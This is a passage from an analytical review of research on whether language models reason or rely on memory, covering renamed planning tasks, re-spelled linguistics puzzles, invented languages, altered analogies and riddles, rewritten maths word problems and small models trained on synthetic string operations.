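Familiar names can cause errors too. The published rules of one game about farmers who trade goods accidentally omit the rule that buying one commodity means giving up another. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash applied the missing rule anyway. They relied on background knowledge of how such a game should work instead of the text, much as people can accept an invalid syllogism because its conclusion is believable.

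### Why the losses differ so much

One reason is the length of the solution. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent and go uncorrected, it completes a plan of n steps with probability pⁿ. Suppose that renaming lowers p from 0.999 to 0.995. The success rate then falls from 99.6% to 98.0% for a four-step plan, but from 82% to 37% for a 200-step plan. In the game results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score gap with placeholders similarly grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten.

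Task size may explain some apparent contradictions between the studies. GPT-4.1 solved 18% of the disguised four-block puzzles in Kharlapenko and colleagues' experiments, but none of Corrêa and colleagues' renamed tasks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 37% fewer Blocksworld tasks when Obadinma and Zhu replaced the names with random English words, using at most five blocks. It solved 84% fewer (3 instead of 19) when Corrêa and colleagues replaced them with random strings, using up to hundreds of blocks.

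The amount of reasoning also matters. QwQ-32B wrote about 3,600 tokens for an ordinary four-block puzzle and 16,000 for a disguised one. A model that has to answer briefly can't do this extra reasoning, which is probably one reason o1-preview solved more than half of the disguised problems when earlier models had solved almost none.

The kind of replacement name affects performance, but no kind is consistently the most harmful. Random strings hurt performance less than ordinary nouns in the games, but in the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 given one worked example solved 26 of 600 problems with misleading words and only 12 with random strings. Random strings avoid false associations but are harder to read and remember, and which effect matters more seems to depend on the model.

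Gemini 3.1 Pro had the strongest result. It solved 6% fewer tasks when random strings replaced the names, which is good evidence that it can reason about a problem's structure in the sense of the working definition. But Corrêa and colleagues did not test it with misleading words, and the studies that used such words tested weaker models. It is therefore not known whether Gemini 3.1 Pro would do as well if, for example, "attack" meant "pick up".

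## Language puzzles with the spelling changed

Researchers can rename the actions in a planning problem freely because the solution doesn't depend on how the names are spelled. Solving a language puzzle often requires finding patterns within the words, such as in their endings and vowels, so any change to the spelling has to preserve those patterns. Khouja and colleagues respelled puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students, in this way to create LingOly-TOO.

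### What the solver has to work out

A typical puzzle gives some phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and asks for new translations. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, reprint one about Pali, an ancient language related to Sanskrit. Its examples include these four:

- *mahāmatto nisīdati*, "The minister sits down."
- *mahāmattam upasamkamanti*, "They visit the minister."
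- *loko mahāmattassa*, "the minister's world"
- *upāsako pucchati*, "The disciple asks."

The word for "minister" ends in *-o* when the minister does something, in *-am* when people do something to him, and in *-assa* when something belongs to him. A student who has never heard of Pali can therefore work out that "the disciple's" should be *upāsakassa*, a word that appears nowhere in the examples.

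A model that learned some Pali in training could skip this work. The contest's organisers often choose obscure languages, but training data now include text in many of them.

### Which letters can change places

Khouja and colleagues re-spell the foreign words by exchanging letters, and remove the language's name and other clues to its origin. The Turkish suffix meaning "without", whose vowel depends on the vowel before it, is a good test of which exchanges are safe. The table applies two changes to four Turkish words. The first moves whole pairs of vowels, so that e and i become o and u, while o and u become ö and ü. The second exchanges only i and u. (A real re-spelling would change consonants as well.)

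| Meaning | Turkish | Whole pairs moved | Only i and u exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| homeless | evsiz | ovsuz | evsuz |
| jobless | işsiz | uşsuz | uşsuz |
| endless | sonsuz | sönsüz | sonsiz |
| unsalted | tuzsuz | tüzsüz | tizsiz |

After the first change, o and u still go with *-suz*, and ö and ü with *-süz*, just as in real Turkish. After the second, e and u go with *-suz*, while o and i go with *-siz*. This breaks up the vowel pairs, so the solver would have to learn the suffix for each vowel separately and could not work out the suffix for a vowel missing from the examples.

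Each puzzle needed its own rules for changing the spelling. Letter combinations such as *sh* changed as a unit, and words that gave solvers a useful hint kept their original spelling. For instance, many students started a puzzle about the language Taa by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the re-spelled puzzles and found that the original solution steps still worked.

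### An eleven-point drop

The benchmark has 82 puzzles with up to six re-spellings each, making 6,995 sub-questions including the originals. An answer counts only if it matches the official one exactly. Khouja and colleagues rejected partial credit because a model can earn it by copying. In one puzzle, the correct translation of "your iguana", addressed to several people, is *kahmanama*, and Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*. Most of the letters are right, but the model could have copied *kahma*, "iguana", from the examples, and it got the possessive wrong, which the question was meant to test.

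The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the re-spelled ones. GPT-5 scored that 48%, with 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest. Writing a chain of thought helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% on the re-spelled puzzles with a chain of thought and 30% without one.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by its worst result across the re-spellings. GPT-5's score then fell to 29%, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But even occasional mistakes make a worst-of-six score low. A model with an 80% chance of answering a one-part question correctly in each spelling would get all six versions right only 26% of the time if its errors were independent. The 11-point drop in the average is better evidence that spelling matters.

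### Checks on the cause

Scores could have dropped because the model can no longer use its knowledge of the language, because it can no longer use memorised answers, or because the strange spelling itself causes trouble. One check is to remove the examples, as Bean and colleagues did in 2024 with LingOly, the benchmark that LingOly-TOO extends. Without the examples, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, some of them by translating sentences into Welsh, but only 2% of the re-spelled ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 5% and 3%. When Khouja and colleagues excluded answers that are easy to guess, such as single digits, GPT-4o's scores were 7% and 1%.

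So re-spelling removed nearly all the answers that GPT-4o could give from knowledge alone. The check can't measure how much knowledge helps a model that also has the examples. A model that knows a little Finnish might use it to choose between two rules that both fit the examples, but would still fail without the examples.

Majmudar and Filatova tried a finer version on 53 of the contest's puzzles, deleting one example from each. Where possible, they deleted an example containing a word that appears in no other example and is necessary to answer at least one question. They told GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to answer "N/A" if the information was insufficient. The models rarely did, and their scores barely changed. Gemini's average on the puzzles it attempted went from 74.7% to 70.4%, and GPT-5.4's from 43.3% to 41.5%. In 21 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as high on a shortened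 version as on the full one, even though it had labelled the shortened version unsolvable when asked to judge it.

Majmudar and Filatova find these cases hard to explain by reasoning from the examples, but they leave open whether memory, knowledge of the language or some other inference is responsible. I would not conclude much from the 21 puzzles, because each score covers the whole puzzle and most questions don't depend on the deleted example. A puzzle counts as one of the 21 if Gemini got the affected question wrong both times.

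A solver can also sometimes answer a question even if a word is missing from the examples. In the Pali puzzle, the deleted example is the only one with *hoti*, "is". One affected question asks for a translation of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the puzzle supplies the words for "king", "god" and "village". A solver could guess "The king is the god of the village" without having seen *hoti*. Translating a sentence with "is" into Pali would be harder, because the solver would have to produce *hoti*.

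If changing the spelling keeps models from using what they know of a language, their scores should fall most in the languages they know best. Scores did fall furthest for some well-known languages, by an average of 59 points on a Japanese and a Finnish puzzle and 57 on an Italian one. Across the benchmark, scores dropped more for languages with more speakers, and this link was statistically significant at the two hardest levels. Khouja and colleagues suggest that models fall back on knowledge of the language when a puzzle is too hard for them.

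The number of speakers is a rough substitute for the amount of training text. Somali has about 24 million speakers, several times as many as Finnish, but there is far more Finnish on the web. Measuring the amount of text directly might show a stronger link, or a link at the easier levels too.

To find out whether memorised answers caused the drop, Khouja and colleagues tested models on five puzzles from the 2025 contest before the puzzles were published. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

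| Model | Original spelling | Re-spelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with chain of thought | 25 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 9 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10 | 8 |

All four models did worse after re-spelling, although none could have seen the answers, so memorised answers can't fully explain the drop. Five puzzles are too few to say how large the effect is.

Khouja and colleagues also gave four models the solution steps for two puzzles. The average score on the re-spelled versions rose from 66% to 76%, so part of the difficulty was finding the rules. They say that giving the steps reduces how much knowledge inflates the scores. To show that, they would also need to give the steps with the original spelling and see whether the gap between the two versions shrank.

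The unfamiliar spelling may also lower scores by itself, because tokenisation can split it into less useful pieces. Khouja and colleagues tested this with Aya 23, a multilingual model, by tokenising the foreign words letter by letter or putting dashes between the letters. Neither method raised the model's score, and they conclude that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop.

With normal tokens, Aya scored 8.7% on the originals and 5.0% after re-spelling. With dashes, it scored 5.1% and 4.5%, so the gap almost disappeared when the dashes split both versions into equally awkward tokens. Some of the original spelling's advantage may therefore come from familiar tokens, but Aya's scores are so low that this may not apply to stronger models.

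### The trial with 172 people

Testing people who don't know a puzzle's language can show whether re-spelling itself makes the puzzle harder. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who spoke only English and had a university degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six puzzles, presented at random in its original or a re-spelled form.

People scored 21.70% on average with the original spelling and 16.00% after re-spelling, a drop of 5.70 percentage points, or about a quarter of the original score. After adjusting for which puzzle each person received, Khouja and colleagues estimate the effect at 5.8 points, with a standard error of 3.1. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 12 points, and the upper end of that range is as large as the drop for the best models on the full benchmark.

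Subtracting the participants' 5.7-point drop from the models' 11-point drop does not show how much of the models' drop came from lost knowledge. The trial used only the two easiest levels, intended for children aged 10 to 14, while the two hardest levels contain 72% of the original sub-questions. The participants' scores also had little room to fall, since random guessing would have scored 9% on average. On the puzzle about Tariana, people scored 7% with the original spelling and zero after re-spelling. On two of the six puzzles, they did slightly better with the new spelling.

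Comparing people and models on the same six puzzles would be fairer, but Khouja and colleagues report two different results for the models. The average score falls from 45% to 37% in one part of the paper and from 27.8% to 15.0% in another. Both drops are larger than the drop for people, though Khouja and colleagues add that models trained to reason lost about as much as people did.

The trial suggests that unfamiliar spelling itself makes the puzzles harder for people. Khouja and colleagues think people may have found the re-spelled puzzles more daunting and made less effort, and participants given those puzzles did tend to give up sooner. Knowing English may also have helped people with some of the original puzzles. For example, the puzzle about Umbrian, an ancient language of Italy, included the Latin word *populum*, which resembles "population".

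### Newer models on new puzzles

LingOly-TOO tested models from 2024 and 2025, and language puzzles have since become much easier for the best systems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were public. Members of the contest's jury graded the answers and explanations by the rules they use for students, without knowing which model wrote them. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 79.5 points, enough for a gold medal and fourth place among 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 60.5, enough for silver.

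Sánchez and colleagues removed the language's name and background information for seven models but kept the original spelling. The average score fell by about 2.6 points. On their automatic measure, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 60.1 to 57.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol from 55.8 to 50.2. None of the seven changes was statistically significant, and they conclude that knowledge of the languages does not determine success.

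With only five problems, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for Claude runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, which includes a drop as big as the one in LingOly-TOO. The models could also still recognise the words. When Sánchez and colleagues asked them to pick the real word of a language from four options, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 75% of the time and Claude 52.5%, while guessing would be right 25% of the time.

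The clearest loss, 5.8 points on the problem about Yélî Dnye, occurred because the researchers deleted the language's name. The name gave human contestants a clue, since *dnye* means "language" and one question asks for the meaning of *nkéli dnye*, "English language".

The gold-medal score is better evidence of reasoning than the test without names. Even the two best-represented languages have less than a megabyte of text each in web collections, so a model could hardly have solved the problems by translating. The jury noticed a weakness in how models used the rules they found. In answering some questions about Yélî Dnye colour words, Gemini incorrectly explained how the words are formed, but it explained this correctly when asked directly in a later question. Each question came in a separate prompt, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

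### Invented languages

Researchers can also avoid known languages by inventing one. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without a chain of thought. Their prompts stated the rules but gave no examples of correct output. The title refers to a popular description of language models as systems that string likely words together without regard to meaning. Zimmerman and colleagues test a strong version of this view, in which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything a model does.

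One group of tasks used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, an ordinary story after seeing a list of the pairs, or a story in a new language made from the pairs. The table shows the median percentage of a story's letter pairs that were on the list. The researchers removed any commentary around the stories before calculating this.

| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list shown | Story in the new language |
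|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, with chain of thought | 0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

These models used the pairs when instructed to, but made little use of them when the pairs were only shown. This rules out simple repetition of the prompt, but copying listed letters on request takes little abstraction.

In another group of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with *-qw*. When the prompt also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, all five versions chose less similar pairs. English text usually puts related verbs near each other, so the models were following the instruction even though it went against the usual pattern.

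The translation tasks are the most demanding. In one of them, *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, where *-jx* marks the past. A model that copies the ending therefore gets the tense wrong. The hardest task, dan-1, combines about 17 rules. Its answers consist mainly of numbers and punctuation and share no characters with the prompt. For example, the prompt contains the word "two" where the correct answer uses "2".

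Qwen with a chain of thought did best on dan-1. Its median answer had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct one, measured by shared character sequences. The median was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Some answers matched the key exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight large training datasets for 19 strings from their prompts and answers, to check whether the models had seen the tasks before. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated contexts. The developers of GPT-4o and Qwen have not published their training data, so those models could still have seen the tasks. But memorised answers are unlikely because the rules are so odd and the tasks so varied.

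The comparison with random strings is weaker evidence. All five versions produced translations closer to the answer key than random strings were, at least on the easier task. A model could do this by copying a few endings from the prompt and putting them in roughly the right places, though exact matches are much harder to get that way.

Dan-1 prevents copying, but models can still use learned associations, since "two" and "2" appear together in many texts. Models have also seen many ciphers and made-up codes in training and may have learned general ways of handling them. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that their results could still count as pattern matching at a more abstract level, and they do not claim to have shown reasoning. Under the working definition used here, an exact answer to dan-1 is still good evidence of reasoning, because the model has to combine many stated rules on unfamiliar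 material, although it does not have to discover those rules as an Olympiad contestant does.

Their claim that the strong view fails even for base models is harder to support. Llama, the only base model in the study, used the rare letter pairs no more reliably when told to write in the new language than when only shown the list, and it had no measurable success on dan-1.

Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the sharp decline on dan-1 to its unfamiliar symbols. But dan-1 also has different rules from the easier translation task, and more of them. Testing the models on a version of dan-1 with the same rules but ordinary letters would show how much of the decline the symbols cause.

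## Familiar puzzles with the facts changed

An invented language leaves a model little to recall. Researchers can also keep a puzzle recognisable but change a detail so that the remembered answer is wrong.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, call such problems counterfactual tasks. One is addition in base 9, where nine is written as "10". The sum 5 + 6 is 11 in ordinary notation but 12 in base 9 (one nine and two ones), so a model that recalls the familiar sum gets it wrong. A model with a general method should do about equally well in both bases. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but Wu and colleagues concluded that part of the models' ability depended on the usual conditions.

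### Alphabets in a new order

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another string in the same way. The table gives one problem in both the ordinary alphabet and a reordered alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Question | i j k l → ? | t n j r → ? |
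| Answer | i j k m | t n j q |

In both versions, the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. The letters are also in the same positions, first to fourth in the example and ninth to twelfth in the question. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet instead will answer t n j s.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3 with 57 students on letter-string problems in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 was more accurate overall, and both did worse on more complicated problems, such as those where the second string had doubled letters. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

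Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in training. They reordered the alphabet and moved the last letter two places along it, so that x y l k became x y l b and the answer to the question above became t n j a. GPT-3 then scored below 10% on four of the six problem types, while 121 students remained accurate. It did about as well as before on the other two types, deleting a repeated letter and putting letters in order, where the answers contain only letters already in the question.

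In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) varied the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed about the same across alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell, most sharply with symbols.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) added harder problems, which brought the number of human participants to 263. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets.

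| Complications added | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 48.8 | 35.0 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 33.3 | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 19.4 | 13.1 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 16.0 | 7.8 | 19.5 |

People lost most of their lead over the models once the problems had a complication. With one complication, people's accuracy also fell substantially on symbols. So the finding that people cope with new alphabets while models do not is clearest for the simplest problems.

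Some of the models' mistakes were the kind that recall would produce, such as using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt. Models also added two letters instead of one or repeated the string from the question, which few people did. About 39% of people's errors followed a defensible alternative rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. For instance, i j k e is right if the rule is to replace the last letter with e.

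### The counting objection

Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that problems with a reordered alphabet also require counting positions, which language models do badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs.

In one problem, q a h v became q a h m, and GPT-4 had to change k w b f in the same way. Without being told to use code or look at positions, it wrote a program that looked up each letter's position in the alphabet, counting from 0. The first string became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second 12, 13, 14, 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places in the alphabet, ran more code and correctly answered k w b t.

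With code, GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems (58%), not significantly different from people's accuracy. In the version published in 2025, Webb, Holyoak and Lu report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% without code, and that the model able to run code solved 22.5% when told not to run any. A chain of thought helped, but less than code. GPT-4 without code could state the distance between two letters of the new alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

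The overall figure hides large differences between problem types. The error counts in the 2024 version imply the following results with code.

| Problem type | Solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 |
| Delete a repeated letter | 18 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 |
| Add a letter to the end | 11 |
| Put the letters in order | 6 |
| Correct a letter that breaks the sequence | 0 |

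Sixteen of those 20 answers followed a valid alternative rule, so the score of zero overstates the failure. In nine of the failures to add a letter, the correct step was two places, but GPT-4 assumed it was one without using code to measure it. This supports the view that counting was the obstacle.

Lewis and Mitchell answer that the problems don't require counting. A solver can see that q comes after r in an altered alphabet without knowing that r is twelfth. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in such an alphabet, it was right at least 99% of the time, even for letters that had moved.

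This is a good objection for one-step problems, but before naming the next letter, the solver must notice that w comes directly after k in the example. GPT-4's trouble with distances suggests that it often could not do this. The two-step problems do require some counting.

The reply thus shows that GPT-4 could often find and apply the rule in altered analogies once it had the letters' positions. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, because GPT-4 with code did about equally well with a second alphabet that Webb and colleagues had just made up.

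The reply doesn't explain how GPT-3 solved the original problems, which was the subject of the dispute. GPT-3 may have relied on familiar sequences in the ordinary alphabet. Code also turns strange letters into numbers such as 5, 6, 7, 8, an even more familiar sequence. Webb and colleagues respond that people also solve new problems by translating them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the translation itself. Under the working definition, GPT-4 with code did reason on many of these problems, because its steps work for any alphabet.

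Counting also can't easily explain a result from Lewis and Mitchell's digit puzzles. The solver fills in the missing digit in a grid of nine cells, such as one with the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 followed by a blank. When the blank could be anywhere in the grid, instead of always last, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked. One possible reason for the drop is that a model can just continue the text when the blank is last. GPT-4 still scored 79.2% when symbols replaced the digits, so unfamiliar characters alone don't explain the drop.

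In another of their tests, solvers had to decide which of two stories was more analogous to a third. Sentence structure offered a shortcut, because the right answer often followed the third story sentence by sentence. When Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the right answers to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's score fell from 31 to 26 out of 36, and people's accuracy fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

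The whole dispute concerns models from 2024 or earlier, and Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason.

### Riddles without the trick

Riddles are better for detecting recall because many appear widely online. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each so that the obvious answer became the right one. The table paraphrases three of them.

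| Riddle | Answer | Altered riddle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cowboy rides in on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. How? | His horse is named Sunday | He rides out on Monday | Monday is the next day |
| Three girls share one umbrella and stay dry. How? | It isn't raining | They have three umbrellas on a rainy walk | Each has an umbrella |
| What has cities but no houses, and forests but no trees? | A map | What has cities, houses, forests and trees? | Earth |

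Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, without an extended reasoning mode. Fascendini and colleagues prompted them for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. In the human experiment, each of 100 participants answered three riddles and three altered riddles. The researchers accepted unexpected answers that resolved the problem logically. For instance, a solver could say the horse was named Sunday even if the cowboy left on Monday. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers.

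| Solver | Riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. Altering a problem can make it harder, as reordering the alphabet may have done, but people found the altered riddles much easier than the originals. Added difficulty therefore probably doesn't explain the models' 34-point drop.

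Models and people also made different kinds of errors. Of the models' errors on altered riddles, 90.8% came from treating the question as a trick, while 57.6% of people's errors on the genuine riddles came from taking the question literally.

Fascendini and colleagues checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is strong evidence that recall helped with the originals and interfered with the altered versions.

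But a model that has memorised a riddle can still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it solved 86.0% of the altered versions, while Claude solved only 34.6%. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models can't yet choose a strategy that suits the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, and the conclusion applies only to models answering without extended reasoning. A model that first checks the remembered answer against the text might notice that the umbrella riddle now mentions rain.

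The comparison between people and models is also less fair on the genuine riddles than on the altered ones, because Fascendini and colleagues discarded people's answers to riddles they already knew but kept the models' answers to riddles they had memorised.

### Word problems with new stories

GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems published in 2021, is another popular test that models may have memorised. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues introduced GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. The new numbers usually change the answer, so remembering the original answer no longer helps.

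*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) changes the story more deeply but keeps the calculation. In one example, Susan bakes 100 cookies for her 6 nephews and her husband takes 4. In the new version, Mala bakes 100 cupcakes for her 6 cousins and 4 of them spoil. Each child still gets (100 − 4) / 6 = 16.

Language models wrote the new problems by either changing the story of an existing question or inventing a question to fit an existing worked answer. Singh and colleagues removed versions that changed the numbers or stayed too close to the original wording, and human reviewers checked the rest. That left 685 versions of the same 100 problems.

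An optional filter then removed problems that looked too easy. If three other language models all solved a problem, the filter kept it only when its similarity to the original fell within a certain range. The main results use a medium setting, which left 300 problems. The strictest setting removed every problem that all three models had solved, leaving 111.

Singh and colleagues tested 12 models and counted them as 14 because they ran two of them at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows how many percentage points each lost compared with the original GSM8K problems.

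| Model | GSM-Symbolic | New stories, no filter | New stories, medium filter | New stories, strictest filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 14.4 |
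| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.5 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 12.7 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal effort | 2.2 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.1, medium effort | 5.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Average | 2.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

Without the filter, new stories lowered scores by about as much as new names and numbers did. The drop from new stories was larger for eight of the 14 and smaller for six. The claim that deeper changes of meaning cause larger drops therefore depends heavily on the filter.

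The filter would lower scores even if the new stories were no harder than the old ones. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems and the three filtering models solve the same 90. The strictest setting would remove those 90, and the model's accuracy would fall from 90% to zero even though no problem had changed. Singh and colleagues did not filter the original problems in the same way, so the fairest comparison is the one without the filter.

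They also rewrote the stories in GSM-Symbolic and in GSM-Plus, a 2024 collection whose changes include added irrelevant sentences and different arithmetic. They emphasise that combining several kinds of change causes the largest drops, averaging up to about 28 points at the strictest setting. Without the filter, new stories increased the average drop on GSM-Symbolic from 2.4 to 4.0 points, while the drop on GSM-Plus shrank from 5.4 to 5.0.

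Some of the new versions also need an extra step. In one version of a problem, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11. In another, she has 1% of her money left, so the solver must first work out that this is $11. Singh and colleagues list such indirect wording among the main causes of failure. It makes the problem slightly harder, whether or not the model has seen the original.

Another drawback of keeping the answer the same is that a model can still succeed by remembering it. Singh and colleagues noticed this because of a faulty item. The original problem mixes 20 litres of grape drink, two-fifths of it water, with the 9 litres of peach drink that remain after a spill. The peach drink is four-sixths water, so the mixture contains 8 + 6 = 14 litres of water. The new version mistakenly makes the peach drink 60% water, which changes the total to 8 + 5.4 = 13.4 litres. Llama 4 Maverick still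 answered 14, and its working used the fraction 2/3, which is not in the new version.

Singh and colleagues suspect that memorisation also explains their results on three tests outside mathematics. Rewriting the questions lowered scores by about 5 points on a test from 2022, barely changed them on one from 2024, and did not lower them on one from 2025. But they tried only two models, and the example they print from the 2022 test is faulty. The question is what period covers a restaurant's happy hour and dinner, which run from 2pm to 10pm, but the official answer is 2pm to 8pm. If other rewritten questions contain similar mistakes, these may account for some of the 5-point drop.

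## Small models trained from scratch on known data

A faulty question showed that Llama 4 Maverick had probably memorised an answer, but researchers can't rely on finding such errors. They usually have to guess how closely a test resembles a commercial model's unpublished training data.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and two other commercial models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string letter by letter and accept or reject it. The models solved 84% to 90% of the problems from public sources but only 21% to 59% of 180 new ones. Shelat and colleagues searched Google, textbooks and code repositories for the new problems and found no copies, though they acknowledge that the training data could still contain them. Many of the new problems combine several conditions, so part of the drop is probably because they are harder.

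Researchers who train a small model from scratch on generated data know every example the model has received. Two such studies reached opposite conclusions about whether models learn to reason.

### Two operations on four letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction F1 F2, the model should write NCCY as its chain of thought and then CCYN as its answer.

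Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on pairs of operations that were missing from the training data. They also tried a third operation, F3, which reverses the string. The table gives the percentage of intermediate steps and answers that were exactly right.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Intermediate step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 F1 | F1 F1 | 100 | 100 |
| F1 F2, F2 F1, F2 F2 | F1 F1 | 100 | 0.01 |
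| F1 F2 | F2 F1 | 0 | 100 |
| F2 F3 | F3 F2 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model had practised both operations in both positions. It correctly turned APPL into NCCY but then applied F2, as it always had after starting with F1, and answered CCYN. The right answer is APPL, since moving each letter 13 places twice returns it to where it started. The 0.01% of answers that were correct were coincidences, because F1 and F2 have the same effect on strings like ANAN. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%.

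The third row shows the reverse, a right answer after a wrong step. The model carried out F1 first, as in training, but the order of F1 and F2 doesn't affect the result. The model got nothing right with F2 and F3, whose order does affect the result.

Changing the length was just as damaging. Models trained only on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to write four letters anyway. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger pretrained models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, on instructions with two operations. Both scored 100% on two operations but at most 0.3% on one or three.

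The researchers varied the prompt's format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols. With 5% noise, Llama's accuracy fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen's to 10%. They conclude that chains of thought are a "brittle mirage" that imitates the reasoning in the training data and fails outside it.

### What the training examples left open

Some of these tests were impossible to pass. In Zhao and colleagues' printed examples of their two hardest conditions, the model trains on F1 F1 and must carry out F1 F2, or trains on F2 F2 and must carry out F1 F1. Each test includes a symbol that never occurs in training, so nobody could work out what it means. The 0% scores in these conditions are therefore not evidence that the model can't reason.

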